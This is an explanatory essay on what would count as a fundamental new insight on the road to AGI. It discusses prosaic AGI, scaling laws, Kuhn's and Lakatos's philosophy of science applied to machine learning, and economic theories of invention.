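# Criteria for what counts as a fundamental new insight in AI development

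## Where the question comes from and the terms needed to discuss it

Artificial intelligence researchers have long disagreed about how machines as capable as people will arrive. Some expect existing methods to be enough, given more computing power and better engineering, while others think a fundamentally new insight is needed first. A common term in that argument, "prosaic AGI", comes from AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's essay "Prosaic AI alignment" of 19 November 2016. AGI, artificial general intelligence, means a system that can do most kinds of mental work about as well as a person. Alignment is the problem of getting such a system to try to do what people want.

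Christiano defined prosaic AGI as an AGI that can replicate human behaviour without "qualitatively new ideas" about how intelligence works, and he put the chance that people will build one above 10%. If no new ideas are coming, he argued, alignment researchers gain little by waiting. Once the system was built, they would know which approach works and the details of its design, and they could run experiments on it. That might make them several times more efficient, but they don't need it to know how to proceed. They may as well start now, especially since he thought alignment proposals depend only weakly on the technical details of the final system.

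He also thought the candidate methods were fairly old. He estimated that someone in 1990, forced to write down a concrete way that an AGI might work, could easily have put 10 to 20% of their probability on the same cluster of methods, and perhaps 20 to 40% if asked specifically what a prosaic AGI would look like. These figures are guesses about a hypothetical forecaster and aren't based on any recorded prediction. He reasoned that learning algorithms given lots of data and computation had been a plausible option for decades, and had done surprisingly well against approaches that require an understanding of how to think.

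The word "prosaic" combines several conditions. The one about "qualitatively new ideas" concerns what people understand about intelligence. Christiano also wrote that a prosaic AGI would turn up no "unknown unknowns", meaning things researchers had not even known to ask about, so this condition concerns surprise. A third condition, whether the method exists yet, comes from his description of prosaic AGI as something for which one could already write the code and say that it might work, given enough computing power and some fiddling with the settings.

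A system can meet some of these conditions and fail others, and today's leading models arguably do. In 2016 Christiano expected that a superhuman prosaic system would most likely learn by reinforcement learning (training by reward), and he thought pushing other frameworks past human level would take new ideas. The network design behind today's leading models dates from 2017, and developers train it first to predict text, so nobody could have written exactly that code in November 2016. But it is hard to argue that the design revealed how intelligence works.

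### The parts of a language model

A neural network is a large calculation with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Its architecture is the pattern of the calculation, and most leading systems use an architecture called the *transformer*. A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each into a list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of similar blocks. At each position it then gives a probability for every token that might come next. Its characteristic component, attention, lets the network give more weight to the parts of the input that matter most for the prediction. Williamson (2026), writing for fellow mathematicians in *AI and humanity's long conversation*, describes the inside as "a big pile of linear algebra".

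The *training objective* is the quantity that training pushes a model to improve. For a language model, it is usually prediction error, or loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over a large amount of text. The loss on a token is 0.69 if the model gave it a probability of one half, and 4.6 if the model gave it one hundredth. Training repeatedly adjusts the parameters by small amounts in the direction that lowers the average.

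*Pretraining* is the stage in which developers apply this objective to text from across the internet, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The resulting model predicts text well but makes a poor assistant. Williamson likens it to a slightly lossy compression of the internet, with output about as likely to contain insults or lies as the corresponding part of the internet.

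*Post-training* is the further training that turns this predictor into something useful. Developers train the model on selected examples and reward both answers that people prefer and answers that a program can check, as in mathematics and code. Post-training used to take less computation than pretraining, but has begun to match and overtake pretraining, according to *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI. The language-model recipe is the whole sequence of pretraining a transformer to predict text, adjusting it through post-training, and then keeping its parameters fixed while people use it.

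*Compute* is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOPs, used to train or run a model. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) estimates that training takes about six FLOPs per parameter for every token of text, so a model with a billion parameters trained on ten billion tokens needs roughly 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs. Running a model also takes compute, and developers now let models use more of it by writing out long chains of reasoning before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of recent gains to post-training and to this extra compute.

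A *scaling law* is a fitted formula that relates a model's error to its size, its data or its compute. Williamson gives the typical form:

L(N, D) = L∞ + A·N^(−α) + B·D^(−β)

Here L is the loss after training, N the number of parameters and D the amount of training data. L∞ is the minimum loss, set by the unpredictability of the text itself, and A, B, α and β are constants that researchers fit to experiments. The exponents α and β determine how fast the loss falls as N and D grow. If α were 0.1, ten times as many parameters would shrink the middle term by about a fifth. The formula mattered because these gains, though small, are regular. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that the power laws hold over many orders of magnitude, so developers can train small models cheaply and predict how a very expensive one will perform.

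The scaling laws are fits to data, and Williamson notes that there is little theory of where the exponents come from. Researchers have also had to correct the laws. Kaplan's group advised developers with more compute to increase model size much faster than data. Chinchilla, a later model with 70 billion parameters, outperformed the 280-billion-parameter Gopher on the same compute because it was trained on four times as much text.

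### Five tests for a fundamental insight

Under the *method test*, an advance is fundamental if it introduces a new architecture or training objective. Genewein and colleagues come close to this test. They treat roughly the language-model recipe as the current paradigm, meaning the shared methods and assumptions that guide the field, and reserve "paradigm shift" for dramatic changes such as "completely novel architectures or optimization procedures". Their candidates include pretraining by reinforcement learning and hardware that imitates spiking neurons. They call work on longer memory, or on models that keep learning after release, "evolutions" of the paradigm, partly because large research communities are already pursuing it. That reason concerns whether an advance is anticipated more than whether its method is new, which helps explain why they discuss Mamba, an architecture meant to avoid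 the heavy computation transformers need for long texts, among the evolutions.

Under the *concept test*, an advance is fundamental if it changes how people understand learning or intelligence. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Foom & Doom 1* that a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" remains to be discovered. He cites the human brain as evidence that this core exists, and says that discovering it would start a new paradigm. A different architecture would not pass the concept test if its designers had found only that it worked better. *Towards Error Centric Intelligence I, Beyond Observational Learning* (2025) similarly argues that missing theory is holding AGI back and that larger and better datasets will not supply it.

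Christiano's 1990 forecaster illustrates the *surprise test*, under which an advance is fundamental if informed earlier researchers would not have expected it. If somebody gave an approach a 10 or 20% probability decades in advance, its success is not very surprising. The test requires a date and a group of forecasters, and changing either can change the result.

Under the *trend test*, an advance is fundamental if it breaks the established relation between capability and compute or time. For example, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares three kinds of model, each trained at a range of sizes: a modern transformer, a "retro" transformer without the main refinements made since 2017, and an LSTM, the kind of network that led language modelling before transformers. The LSTM appeared to have a significantly different scaling exponent from the modern transformer, while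 the refinements since 2017 barely affected the exponent. By this test, the move to transformers counts as a break, but the later refinements do not, however useful they were.

Under the last test, the *transfer test*, an advance is fundamental if alignment methods built for the old systems stop working on the new ones. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes expects this to happen with the paradigm he foresees. Its designers would specify rewards in code, whereas people can instruct today's language models in ordinary language, and he thinks some alignment failures would therefore return as serious, unsolved problems. He also doubts that using AIs to help supervise other AIs would help much in that paradigm. An advance could be fundamental in this sense even if it looked modest to an engineer.

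### One case on which the tests disagree

AI's recent record in mathematics shows how far these verdicts can differ. Williamson, a mathematician at the University of Sydney, writes that only two years ago he and many colleagues predicted that language models would not give mathematicians useful answers. When he began preparing a public lecture in May 2026, he still felt he needed slides to persuade his audience that the models could sometimes help with research, but a few months later nobody needed persuading. Genewein and colleagues list a proof of finite-time blow-up for the forced Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, and a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which limits how much faster quantum computers can be.

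This case passes the surprise test, at least with mathematicians as the judges. People inside AI companies who were watching internal results may have been much less surprised.

The method looks old. Williamson describes the models behind these developments as sharing one basic recipe, a transformer trained to predict the next token and then post-trained. He traces next-token prediction back to 1948, when Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, generated imitation English by choosing each letter or word according to what tends to follow the previous one. But rewarding a model for answers that a program can verify is a different objective from predicting the next word, and someone who applies the method test strictly could count that as new. The leading companies also keep many details of their post-training secret, so outsiders can judge only the published part.

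The answer on the concept test seems to be no, or not yet. Williamson stresses that the basic ideas are simple, and lists as open mysteries how such networks generalise and what happens inside them. A model can prove a theorem without anyone having learned why models of this kind can do so.

The result of the trend test depends on what is plotted. Scaling laws of the kind above predict error on text, not the ability to prove theorems. A plot of loss against compute may be smooth over the same years in which a plot of solved research problems jumps. For the transfer test, a correct proof provides no evidence about whether the methods that keep a chatbot honest also work on the system that found the proof. GPT-3 raised much the same puzzle in 2020, because it used a familiar design at larger scale but could do something new.

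### What depends on the answer

The question matters most directly for forecasts of when AGI will arrive. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) write that arguably the central disagreement in the field is whether scaling existing architectures will be enough or "fundamentally new approaches" will be required. People who think scaling will be enough expect AGI as soon as the late 2020s or early 2030s. Those who expect a paradigm shift give later and more varied dates, from the 2030s and 2040s if targeted improvements to deep learning are enough to the 2050s or later if the field needs a more radical departure.

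Some of this spread comes from differences in how researchers use the terms. Sarma and colleagues put people who want improved architectures in the same "paradigm shift" camp as people with much stronger doubts about deep learning, and note that the camp disagrees over whether the missing work is evolutionary or revolutionary. Genewein and colleagues report a relatively broad consensus that the current recipe is insufficient for human-level AGI, yet they regard several of the missing ingredients as evolutions. Two researchers could therefore agree on everything that is missing and still answer differently when a survey asks whether AGI needs a new paradigm.

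The claim that AGI needs a new insight also does not imply that AGI is far away. Byrnes believes that the insight is still missing, but he expects a far more powerful and compute-efficient kind of AI to emerge suddenly once somebody finds it. In a 2019 interview with the research group AI Impacts, Christiano said he had no strong view on whether learning that AGI would not come by the prosaic route should make his timelines longer or shorter (AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*).

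The same disagreement affects investment. Williamson thinks scaling laws largely explain the money spent on AI and data centres over the last five years, because they suggest that a given outlay will bring a predictable improvement. Sarma and colleagues put infrastructure spending by Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta at more than $300 billion a year, based on early-2025 plans that the companies have since exceeded. By comparison, Cyc, the most ambitious single project of the 1980s boom in hand-coded expert systems, received about $500 million over a decade. The spending is weaker evidence for the scaling view than its size suggests, because each firm may be investing to guard against a rival getting there first. If scaling falls short, some of that money would do more good in research on alternatives, such as the AI researcher Yann LeCun's proposed design, which learns abstract representations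 of the world by observation instead of predicting tokens.

For alignment researchers, the question is whether their current work will apply to the systems that matter. Christiano told AI Impacts that each family of algorithms is potentially "a different game", and that if AGI came from something other than learned policies, his own approach might be "totally useless". He still expected the families to share many subproblems. For example, he thought aligning an expert system would involve a lot of the same reasoning as aligning a system that learns.

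## Kuhn's paradigms and Lakatos's research programmes applied to machine learning

AI researchers who argue over whether AGI needs a "new paradigm" are using a term from the history of physics and chemistry. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Thomas Kuhn used it to explain why scientists in a mature field agree on so much, and why that agreement occasionally breaks down. A few years later, the philosopher Imre Lakatos offered a rival account, in which scientists work within long-running research programmes and judge them by their predictions. To apply Kuhn's account, we would look at whether a community's commitments and standards changed, while for Lakatos's we would look at whether the central claim behind a line of work keeps leading to new predictions that come true.

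### Kuhn on normal science and revolutions

Kuhn divided the history of a science into "normal" and "revolutionary" periods. In normal periods, scientists solve puzzles and don't try to test the theory that guides them. Like someone doing a crossword, they expect a solution to exist and familiar methods to reach it. If a result doesn't fit, they ignore it or explain it away if they can. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, such an anomaly becomes serious when it undermines everyday work, for example by casting doubt on an instrument that everyone uses. When enough serious anomalies pile up, scientists lose confidence in their theory, which Kuhn called a crisis. A revolution follows if the community replaces its old commitments with new ones that deal with the worst anomalies.

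Scientific revolutions may discard explanations that the earlier theory provided, which philosophers call Kuhn-loss. Descartes had explained the motion of the planets by whirlpools of fluid that carried them round the sun. Newton's gravity acted at a distance with no underlying mechanism, and many people in the seventeenth century held that against him. Once physicists had accepted his theory, they stopped asking for a mechanism, and they later counted it in favour of Coulomb's law of electrical attraction that it resembled Newton's equation.

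The change in what physicists demanded is an example of *incommensurability*, the lack of a common measure between paradigms. Kuhn took the term from geometry, where no single unit exactly measures both the side and the diagonal of a square, although people can still compare them in many respects. The Encyclopedia distinguishes three kinds. People on either side of a revolution may apply different standards, see different things in the same scene, or mean different things by the same word. For example, "mass" in Newton's sense is conserved, but in Einstein's sense it can turn into energy.

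Kuhn denied that this made theory choice irrational. Scientists share values such as accuracy, simplicity and fruitfulness, but they weigh them differently, and no "neutral algorithm" will bring them all to the same decision. For example, an inconsistency in early quantum theory seemed unacceptable to Einstein, while Bohr expected ordinary work to resolve it.

### What "paradigm" can refer to

Kuhn's book uses the word "paradigm" loosely. Margaret Masterman, a philosopher who also worked on machine translation, listed its senses in the book. Kuhn reported her total as at least twenty-two, while Kindi, in *Kuhn's Paradigms*, gives it as twenty-one. Masterman put the senses into three groups, which she describes in a passage that the blog Vridar (2022) quotes: a whole worldview, a set of habits, and something that may be no more than "a single piece of apparatus" if it gets puzzles solved.

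Kuhn accepted much of the criticism. In a 1969 postscript he reduced the senses of "paradigm" to two. The *disciplinary matrix*, a term he later dropped, is everything that members of a scientific community share, including formulas, favourite analogies, values and solved problems. An *exemplar* is one of those solved problems, used as a model for solving new ones. Kuhn thought exemplars mattered more than philosophers had noticed. Students often understand a physics chapter but can't do the exercises until they see that a new problem resembles one they have already solved. Kindi argues that the two senses belong together, since a community builds its tradition by following its model achievements.

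AlexNet, the neural network that won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012, is a good example of an exemplar in AI. Deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, is a disciplinary matrix if it includes the software, the benchmarks and practitioners' faith in large datasets. The transformer alone is closer to Masterman's piece of apparatus. A researcher who says that AGI needs a new paradigm might mean replacing any of these, and replacing the transformer would be a much smaller change than replacing deep learning.

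Kuhn also made two concessions in 1969 that matter for AI. He wrote that a revolution may be small, affecting a community of perhaps fewer than twenty-five people. He also called crisis only "the usual prelude" to a revolution, and added that a new instrument from another specialty can cause a crisis. These concessions make it easier to find revolutions in AI's history, but they also make the label less informative. If a change in the commitments of two dozen specialists is enough, AI could have many revolutions on the way to AGI without anyone finding the missing insight that Byrnes, for example, expects.

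### Lakatos on research programmes

Lakatos thought scientists were right to protect their central ideas from refutation, up to a point. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), each research programme has a *hard core* of claims that its members refuse to give up, and a *protective belt* of auxiliary hypotheses that connect the core to observations. A failed prediction shows only that something in the core or the belt is wrong, so members keep the core and change the belt. The programme's *positive heuristic* is a partly worked-out set of hints about how to change it. For example, when a planet strayed from its expected orbit, Newtonians were to look for another body whose gravity might be pulling on it.

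Since every programme has unsolved anomalies, Lakatos judged programmes by how their theories developed over time. A programme is *progressive* if each new version makes predictions that earlier versions, rival programmes and common opinion would not have made, and if some of those predictions come true. For example, Halley used Newton's mechanics to calculate when a comet seen in 1682 would return, and it reappeared on schedule at the end of 1758. A programme is *degenerating* if its members predict nothing new, or if their new predictions keep failing and they explain the failures away. Lakatos's example was Marxism, whose followers had expected the first socialist revolution in the most industrialised society and afterwards devised explanations of why it had happened in Russia. He treated these verdicts as matters of degree, and as provisional, because a degenerating programme can recover.

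Lakatos's idea of novelty resembles the surprise test but can point to the opposite conclusion. For Lakatos, a result that surprises everyone except a programme's own members is evidence that their old core is sound. So if a new AI capability surprises outsiders but the system's builders had predicted it, that supports the view that no new insight was needed.

### Model types and successive paradigms in AI

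Dotan and Milli (2020), in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, compare Kuhn's paradigms and Lakatos's research programmes with what they call model-types, such as neural networks, decision trees and support vector machines (a method that separates categories by drawing the widest possible boundary between them). Researchers committed to a model-type try to extend it to problems it handles badly. When Dotan and Milli wrote, for example, deep learning was weak at causal, logical and probabilistic reasoning, so its supporters worked on those. They look for solutions within the type, for example by changing the number of layers. If a model still fails, they may blame a shortage of data or compute, much as Lakatos's scientists blame their instruments. They also build the tools their type needs. Facebook and Google developed free software for deep learning, and Nvidia designed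 chips for it, which made it easier for other researchers to choose deep learning.

Dotan and Milli also point out that a model-type is not a theory and doesn't consist of hypotheses as Newton's programme did. A research community can therefore organise itself around something that serves most of the functions of a paradigm but involves little theory. So a paradigm shift doesn't prove that the concept test has been met. Researchers could replace one model-type with another, and gain new tools, problems and leading figures, without learning anything more about intelligence.

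Dhar (2023), in *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence*, applies Kuhn more directly. He describes four paradigms since the late 1960s, in which each new one overcame an obstacle that had stalled the last. In expert systems, engineers wrote down specialists' knowledge as if-then rules. Extracting reliable rules from experts was hard and could take years or decades, and the systems became brittle as they grew. In the machine learning of the late 1980s and 1990s, programs learned relationships from examples, but people had to prepare the data. For instance, they had to describe a hospital scan as a list of features such as "inflammation". Deep learning removed much of that labour, because a network with many layers can work from the raw image. Dhar's fourth paradigm, general intelligence, began with pretrained models such as GPT-3, which people can use for tasks that nobody trained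 them to do.

Dhar's stalled expert systems look a lot like Kuhn's crisis, but his later transitions look less Kuhnian. He presents each paradigm as keeping the earlier sources of knowledge and adding new ones, so the sequence is largely cumulative, whereas Kuhn said that revolutions are not. Dhar's account does include one clear case of Kuhn-loss. Anyone could read the rules in an expert system one by one, but a neural network spreads the same knowledge over the connections between artificial neurons, and researchers still struggle to say what any part of it means.

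### Scaling as a research programme

A hard core in Lakatos's sense must make a claim, so the belief that AI improves mainly through scale can serve as one, but the transformer itself cannot. One candidate comes from "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by Rich Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning. Sutton wrote that researchers repeatedly build human knowledge into their systems, which helps for a while and then holds them back, and that general methods that use growing compute win in the end. His cases include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, and he thought search and learning were the two methods that could scale without limit.

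The other candidate is the *scaling hypothesis*, which in its strong form holds that training ever larger versions of existing kinds of neural network will be enough to produce general intelligence. This is a much riskier claim than Sutton's core, which would survive if progress with transformers stopped and some other compute-intensive learning method took over. The strong scaling hypothesis would then be false. Sutton himself already holds one view without the other, since he said in a 2025 interview that he considers language models a dead end. Evidence for "The Bitter Lesson" is therefore not necessarily evidence that AGI will be prosaic.

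Both versions give researchers much the same positive heuristic. If a model does badly, they should give it more data, parameters or compute before designing a special component for the task, and if something prevents them from making the model bigger, they should remove that obstacle.

Some of the programme's predictions have succeeded. AlexNet's designers wrote in 2012 that their results could improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets" (GPUs are the chips used for training). Error rates in the ImageNet contest then fell steadily, but this isn't a clean test, because researchers were also improving the networks' designs during those years. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 describes a cleaner one. The company fitted a power law to the losses of smaller models, which had used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The curve accurately predicted GPT-4's final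 loss on a body of computer code that was not in its training data. This is the closest AI has come to the prediction of Halley's comet's return, since it was numerical and concerned a system far outside the range of the earlier data.

Chinchilla is a good example of a correction that the protective belt absorbed. Kaplan's advice to increase model size much faster than data was an auxiliary hypothesis, and when it turned out to be wrong, developers changed the ratio and carried on scaling. Lakatos would have approved of the change because it led to the new and correct prediction that a smaller model trained on more text would outperform a larger one trained on less.

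One remaining weakness is that a scaling law predicts only loss, whereas Halley predicted the thing people cared about. Expecting "something impressive" from GPT-4 was a much vaguer forecast than the one the curve gave for its loss. Another weakness is that supporters can protect the core too easily. If gains from pretraining slow down and they turn to reinforcement learning, and then to longer reasoning at run time, the claim that scaling works may come to mean only that spending more on something will help. Whether that is degeneration depends on what they said beforehand. In 2019 Sutton had named search, which uses compute at run time, as one of his two methods, so the turn to longer reasoning fits his core naturally, but it is a repair for someone who had predicted that larger networks alone would be enough.

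### Whether past changes involved crisis and incommensurability

The move from symbolic AI (programs that follow explicit rules, including expert systems) to deep learning is the best candidate for a Kuhnian revolution, but deep learning mostly did not replace the approach that had been in crisis. Expert systems ran into trouble decades before 2012, and mostly other kinds of machine learning took over from them. There is little sign of a crisis in image recognition, the field where deep learning became famous. Nobody entered a deep learning system in the ImageNet contests of 2010 and 2011, and the best error rate in those years was 25.8%. AlexNet reduced it to 16.4% in 2012, and by 2014 nearly all the entries used deep learning. Researchers switched because a rival method had done much better, and many had probably not thought their own approach was in trouble.

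The rival was also old, as Frank Rosenblatt had published his perceptron, an early neural network, in 1958. Dotan and Milli quote three leaders of deep learning, Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, as saying that mainstream researchers had "largely forsaken" the type of network that won in 2012. Lakatos's account suits this history better than Kuhn's because it allows a programme to decline for years and then recover.

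Kuhn thought that young sciences have several competing schools until a notable achievement draws most researchers into one. Machine learning had several schools before 2012, each with its own type of model, and one dominated afterwards. AlexNet can therefore also be read as the achievement that brought about the field's first broad consensus, in which case machine learning has not yet had a revolution that overturned one.

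Incommensurability is easier to find. Mycin, a 1970s expert system for diagnosing blood diseases, can't be placed on a plot of loss against training compute, because it did not learn or predict text. The meaning of "knowledge" also changed. To the builders of expert systems it meant something a doctor could state, such as a rule linking excess bilirubin to pallor, while in machine learning, Dhar writes, the criterion for knowledge became accurate prediction. The goal may have changed as well. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* recalls that AI researchers once tried to develop a working theory of cognition, and says that most people in the field have now given up the ambition to understand minds. Someone who still has that ambition could reasonably say that a very capable language model doesn't address their question.

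The replacement of LSTMs by transformers involved neither a crisis nor incommensurability in Kuhn's sense. An LSTM processes text one token after another, which makes it hard to split the work of training on a single passage across many processors. Researchers considered this a nuisance, but they had not lost confidence in the approach, and LSTM-based systems were still improving. In 2017 the transformer's designers tested it on the same English–German and English–French translation benchmarks as its predecessors, so researchers who preferred LSTMs could compare the scores directly. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* also plotted the two kinds of model on the same axes to compare their scaling exponents.

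Dotan and Milli would presumably count this as a change inside deep learning, since they treat the mathematical operations between layers as settings researchers adjust. But it was a break by the trend test. Kuhn's criteria can therefore miss changes that matter a great deal for forecasting. A new architecture can make each extra unit of compute more valuable while standards, objectives and training data stay the same.

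### The engineering objection

Kuhn wrote about the natural sciences, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, and AI is at least partly engineering. Physicists don't change the laws of nature by choosing a different theory, but engineers who choose a different design get a different machine, and they can run the old and new machines on the same task. If the new one makes fewer errors, incommensurability seems to be little obstacle to comparing them.

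Some AI safety researchers have developed this objection into the idea of a *design paradigm*, a family of blueprints together with a way of reasoning about the things people build from them. Innovation economists have a related concept, the technological paradigm. Design paradigms should be less incommensurable than scientific ones because they commit people to only part of a worldview. Car and locomotive engineers, for example, rely on the same physics, and neither group needs to convert the other. People can compare designs by whether the builders have good reason to expect them to work across the conditions they will meet, whether they do so at an acceptable cost, and whether users can control them.

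The debate over Eric Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services shows how the criteria help. Drexler proposed in 2019 that advanced AI might take the form of many services with limited tasks instead of one general agent. Some critics answered that the services would eventually combine into an agent anyway, an objection about whether the design is stable. Others said that the services guarding the rest would be as hard to align as an agent, an objection about control. Others expected integrated agents to be more useful or cheaper. Drexler's supporters can understand all of these objections and say what evidence would answer them, so the two sides are not working in incommensurable paradigms in Kuhn's sense.

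The main reply to the engineering objection is that someone has to choose the task on which the machines compete. Dotan and Milli use ImageNet to make this point. Its established rival, PASCAL VOC, had 20 categories and about 20,000 images in 2010, while ImageNet's contest had 1,000 categories and nearly 1.5 million images. When the ImageNet team first presented the database in 2009, sceptics asked why anyone would want thousands of categories when programs could not yet recognise one object well. Deep learning systems from Jürgen Schmidhuber's group won four computer vision contests in the sixteen months before AlexNet won the ImageNet contest in 2012, but had much less effect on the field. ImageNet's size suited deep learning, and AlexNet's win persuaded people that progress should come from large datasets and a lot of compute. The compute used for leading results had doubled about every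 two years before 2012 and doubled about every three and a half months afterwards.

Choosing such contests also means choosing between values. Dotan and Milli argue that evaluating models with abundant compute favours rich companies, that large datasets put privacy at risk, and that heavy computation harms the environment. Accuracy is not a neutral standard either. American law forbids lenders to use race in loan decisions, and most people would want to keep that rule even if a lender showed that race made its predictions more accurate.

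The reply shows that one contest could not justify the move to deep learning, but Dotan and Milli argue only that researchers with different commitments disagree about standards, not that they cannot understand one another. Such a disagreement can shrink, because a method may later succeed on problems that its critics chose. In 2019 logical reasoning was a recognised weakness of deep learning. Language models have since produced proofs of open conjectures, and some of these have been verified by proof-checking programs, which apply explicit logical rules in the old symbolic style. Somebody who thought in 2019 that ImageNet was a distraction because reasoning was the real test now has to accept these proofs as a success by their own standard.

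The other half of the disagreement, about which work to fund, has not shrunk in the same way. A proof shows that the method can do the task, but not whether the compute was worth its cost or who should be able to afford it. Two researchers can accept all the same scores and still disagree about which line of work deserves the next grant, if one cares mostly about performance and the other wants systems that small laboratories can build and inspect.

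## New principles and new combinations in theories of invention

If AI is at least partly engineering, accounts of how engineers invent may suit it better than accounts of how physicists come to accept new theories. Economists have written several accounts of invention. Most start from the observation that inventors build new things out of old ones, but they disagree about when the result is more than a rearrangement.

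### Invention as combination

In a 1911 book, the economist Joseph Schumpeter described economic development as carrying out "new combinations" of things people already had. Bresnahan, another economist, says Schumpeter was probably the first to point out that most technical progress reuses existing innovations. Schumpeter didn't think this made the results minor. He remarked that you can add as many mail coaches as you like and never get a railway. The railway combined rails, wagons and steam engines, which were all familiar from mining. People who doubt that larger language models will reach AGI make a similar argument, but they still have to show that enlarging a language model is like adding mail coaches.

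Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, turned the idea into a model of economic growth. He compared research to an agricultural station where breeders cross existing plant varieties and then cross the successful hybrids again. The number of possible crosses grows much faster than the number of varieties. A hundred ideas make 4,950 pairs, and two hundred make 19,900. Researchers would soon have more candidates than they could examine, so Weitzman concluded that growth is limited mainly by the ability to develop potential ideas into usable form. In AI, this would mean that a laboratory able to test more combinations could make faster progress even without new ingredients. But the model describes the total flow of ideas, so it can't be used to identify a fundamental one.

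### Paradigms, trajectories and arrangements of parts

*Technological paradigms and technological trajectories* (Dosi, 1982) adapts Kuhn's idea of a paradigm to industry. A technological paradigm is a model of a technology and the problems that arise from that model. Wikipedia's *Technological paradigm* gives the example of the microprocessor, whose designers work on increasing its computing power and reducing its size. Working on such problems produces a path of gradual improvement, called a trajectory, and one paradigm can have several. On this account, a fundamental change gives engineers a different model and different problems.

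Improvements along a trajectory can add up to a large advance. Dosi and Nelson (2009), in *Technical Change and Industrial Dynamics as Evolutionary Processes*, quote Bernard de Mandeville, who wrote in 1714 that people credit the warship to individual genius when it came from generations of builders of ordinary talent. They also compare a technology to a recipe, meaning a design plus the steps for making it, and warn that two recipes with similar steps may need very different amounts of input. Similarly, a small change in method could greatly reduce the compute an AI model needs. That change would be a minor advance by the method test but possibly a major one by the trend test.

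Henderson and Clark (1990), in *Architectural Innovation*, objected to sorting innovations into just two kinds, incremental and radical. A company has to know about its product's components and how they fit together. An innovation can make either kind of knowledge obsolete without affecting the other, which gives four types of innovation.

| Type | Ideas behind the components | Links between components | Example |
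|---|---|---|---|
| Incremental | Kept and refined | Unchanged | Better blades for a ceiling fan |
| Modular | Replaced | Unchanged | Digital instead of analogue dialling in a telephone |
| Architectural | Kept | Changed | A portable fan, for a maker of ceiling fans |
| Radical | Replaced | Changed | Central air conditioning |

Architectural innovations can do surprising damage to established companies. In the mid-1970s, Xerox's competitors began selling copiers that were much smaller and more reliable than Xerox's. These machines required little new science, and Xerox had invented the core technologies, but it took almost eight years to bring out a competitive product and lost half its market share in that time. Henderson and Clark explain that once an industry settles on a dominant design, companies stop exploring other arrangements, and their knowledge of how the parts fit together becomes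 routine. Staff then find it hard to see which of that knowledge is out of date.

Their question resembles the one behind the transfer test, because both concern how much of what people already know will still be useful. They add that the four types are matters of degree, so an innovation may be more or less architectural.

### A new principle for a purpose

In *The structure of invention* (2007), W. Brian Arthur, an economist at the Santa Fe Institute, agrees that every technology is a combination, but defines a technology as radically new if it achieves its purpose by a principle not used for that purpose before. By a principle, he means the idea of using a phenomenon for some purpose. The reflection of radio waves by metal objects is a phenomenon, which exists whether or not anyone uses it, and the idea of using those reflections to find distant aircraft is a principle. Arthur reaches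 his definition by asking whether a technology's purpose, components, architecture or base principle has to change before people recognise a new invention. Personal computers change their purposes all the time, and sometimes their components or architecture, but they remain personal computers, so he concludes that the principle has to change.

Radar qualifies because people had previously detected aircraft beyond the horizon by listening for them. The turbojet qualifies because it replaced the piston engine and propeller with thrust from a gas turbine. James Watt's steam engine does not qualify, because it added a separate condenser to Thomas Newcomen's engine but kept the same base principle. Arthur calls it an improvement, though he notes that an improvement can matter more to the economy than a pure invention. The small copiers that hurt Xerox would presumably be improvements too.

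For Arthur, the principle behind a radical invention only has to be new to the purpose. Frank Whittle, one of the turbojet's inventors, considered rockets, turbine-driven propellers and a fan powered by a piston engine, all borrowed from other uses, before he thought of replacing the piston engine with a turbine. Arthur thinks we can usually find some vague earlier version of a principle. For example, in 1904, three decades before radar, a German engineer patented a radio device for preventing collisions at sea. An invention can therefore be radical in Arthur's sense without surprising well-informed people.

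Finding a principle may also be easier than making it work. By the late 1930s many physicists knew that a nuclear chain reaction could be a powerful source of energy. To build a bomb, they had to separate one form of uranium from another that is chemically almost identical. One method was to push uranium gas through a porous barrier. Even in ideal conditions, a single unit could enrich the gas by a factor of only 1.0043, so engineers had to link thousands of them. The gas also corroded the seals, so they had to develop new ones from Teflon. Arthur calls invention recursive because each solution may raise a smaller problem that needs an invention of its own.

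This complicates the idea of prosaic AGI. Christiano may be right that the basic principle, learning from a lot of data with a lot of compute, was available to a forecaster in 1990. But building AGI might still require several difficult inventions at lower levels, and someone looking at those inventions could reasonably deny that the work was prosaic.

### What patents show about new and old ingredients

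Researchers can use patent records to count how often inventors use new ingredients. Examiners at the US patent office label each patent with one or more of about 161,000 codes for the technologies responsible for its novelty. In *Invention as a combinatorial process*, Youn, Strumsky and colleagues (2015) used these codes to study American patents from 1790 to 2010 and found that 77% had at least two. The share of patents with a single code fell from nearly half in the nineteenth century to about 12% in recent years.

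New codes became rare after about 1870, although the number of patents kept growing. Throughout the period, about 60% of patents had a combination of codes that had not appeared before, and the rest reused an old one. Youn and colleagues conclude that inventors now work almost entirely by combining existing technologies. They also point out that many combinations remain untried, as Weitzman would expect. The 161,000 codes can form about 13 billion pairs, not counting larger sets.

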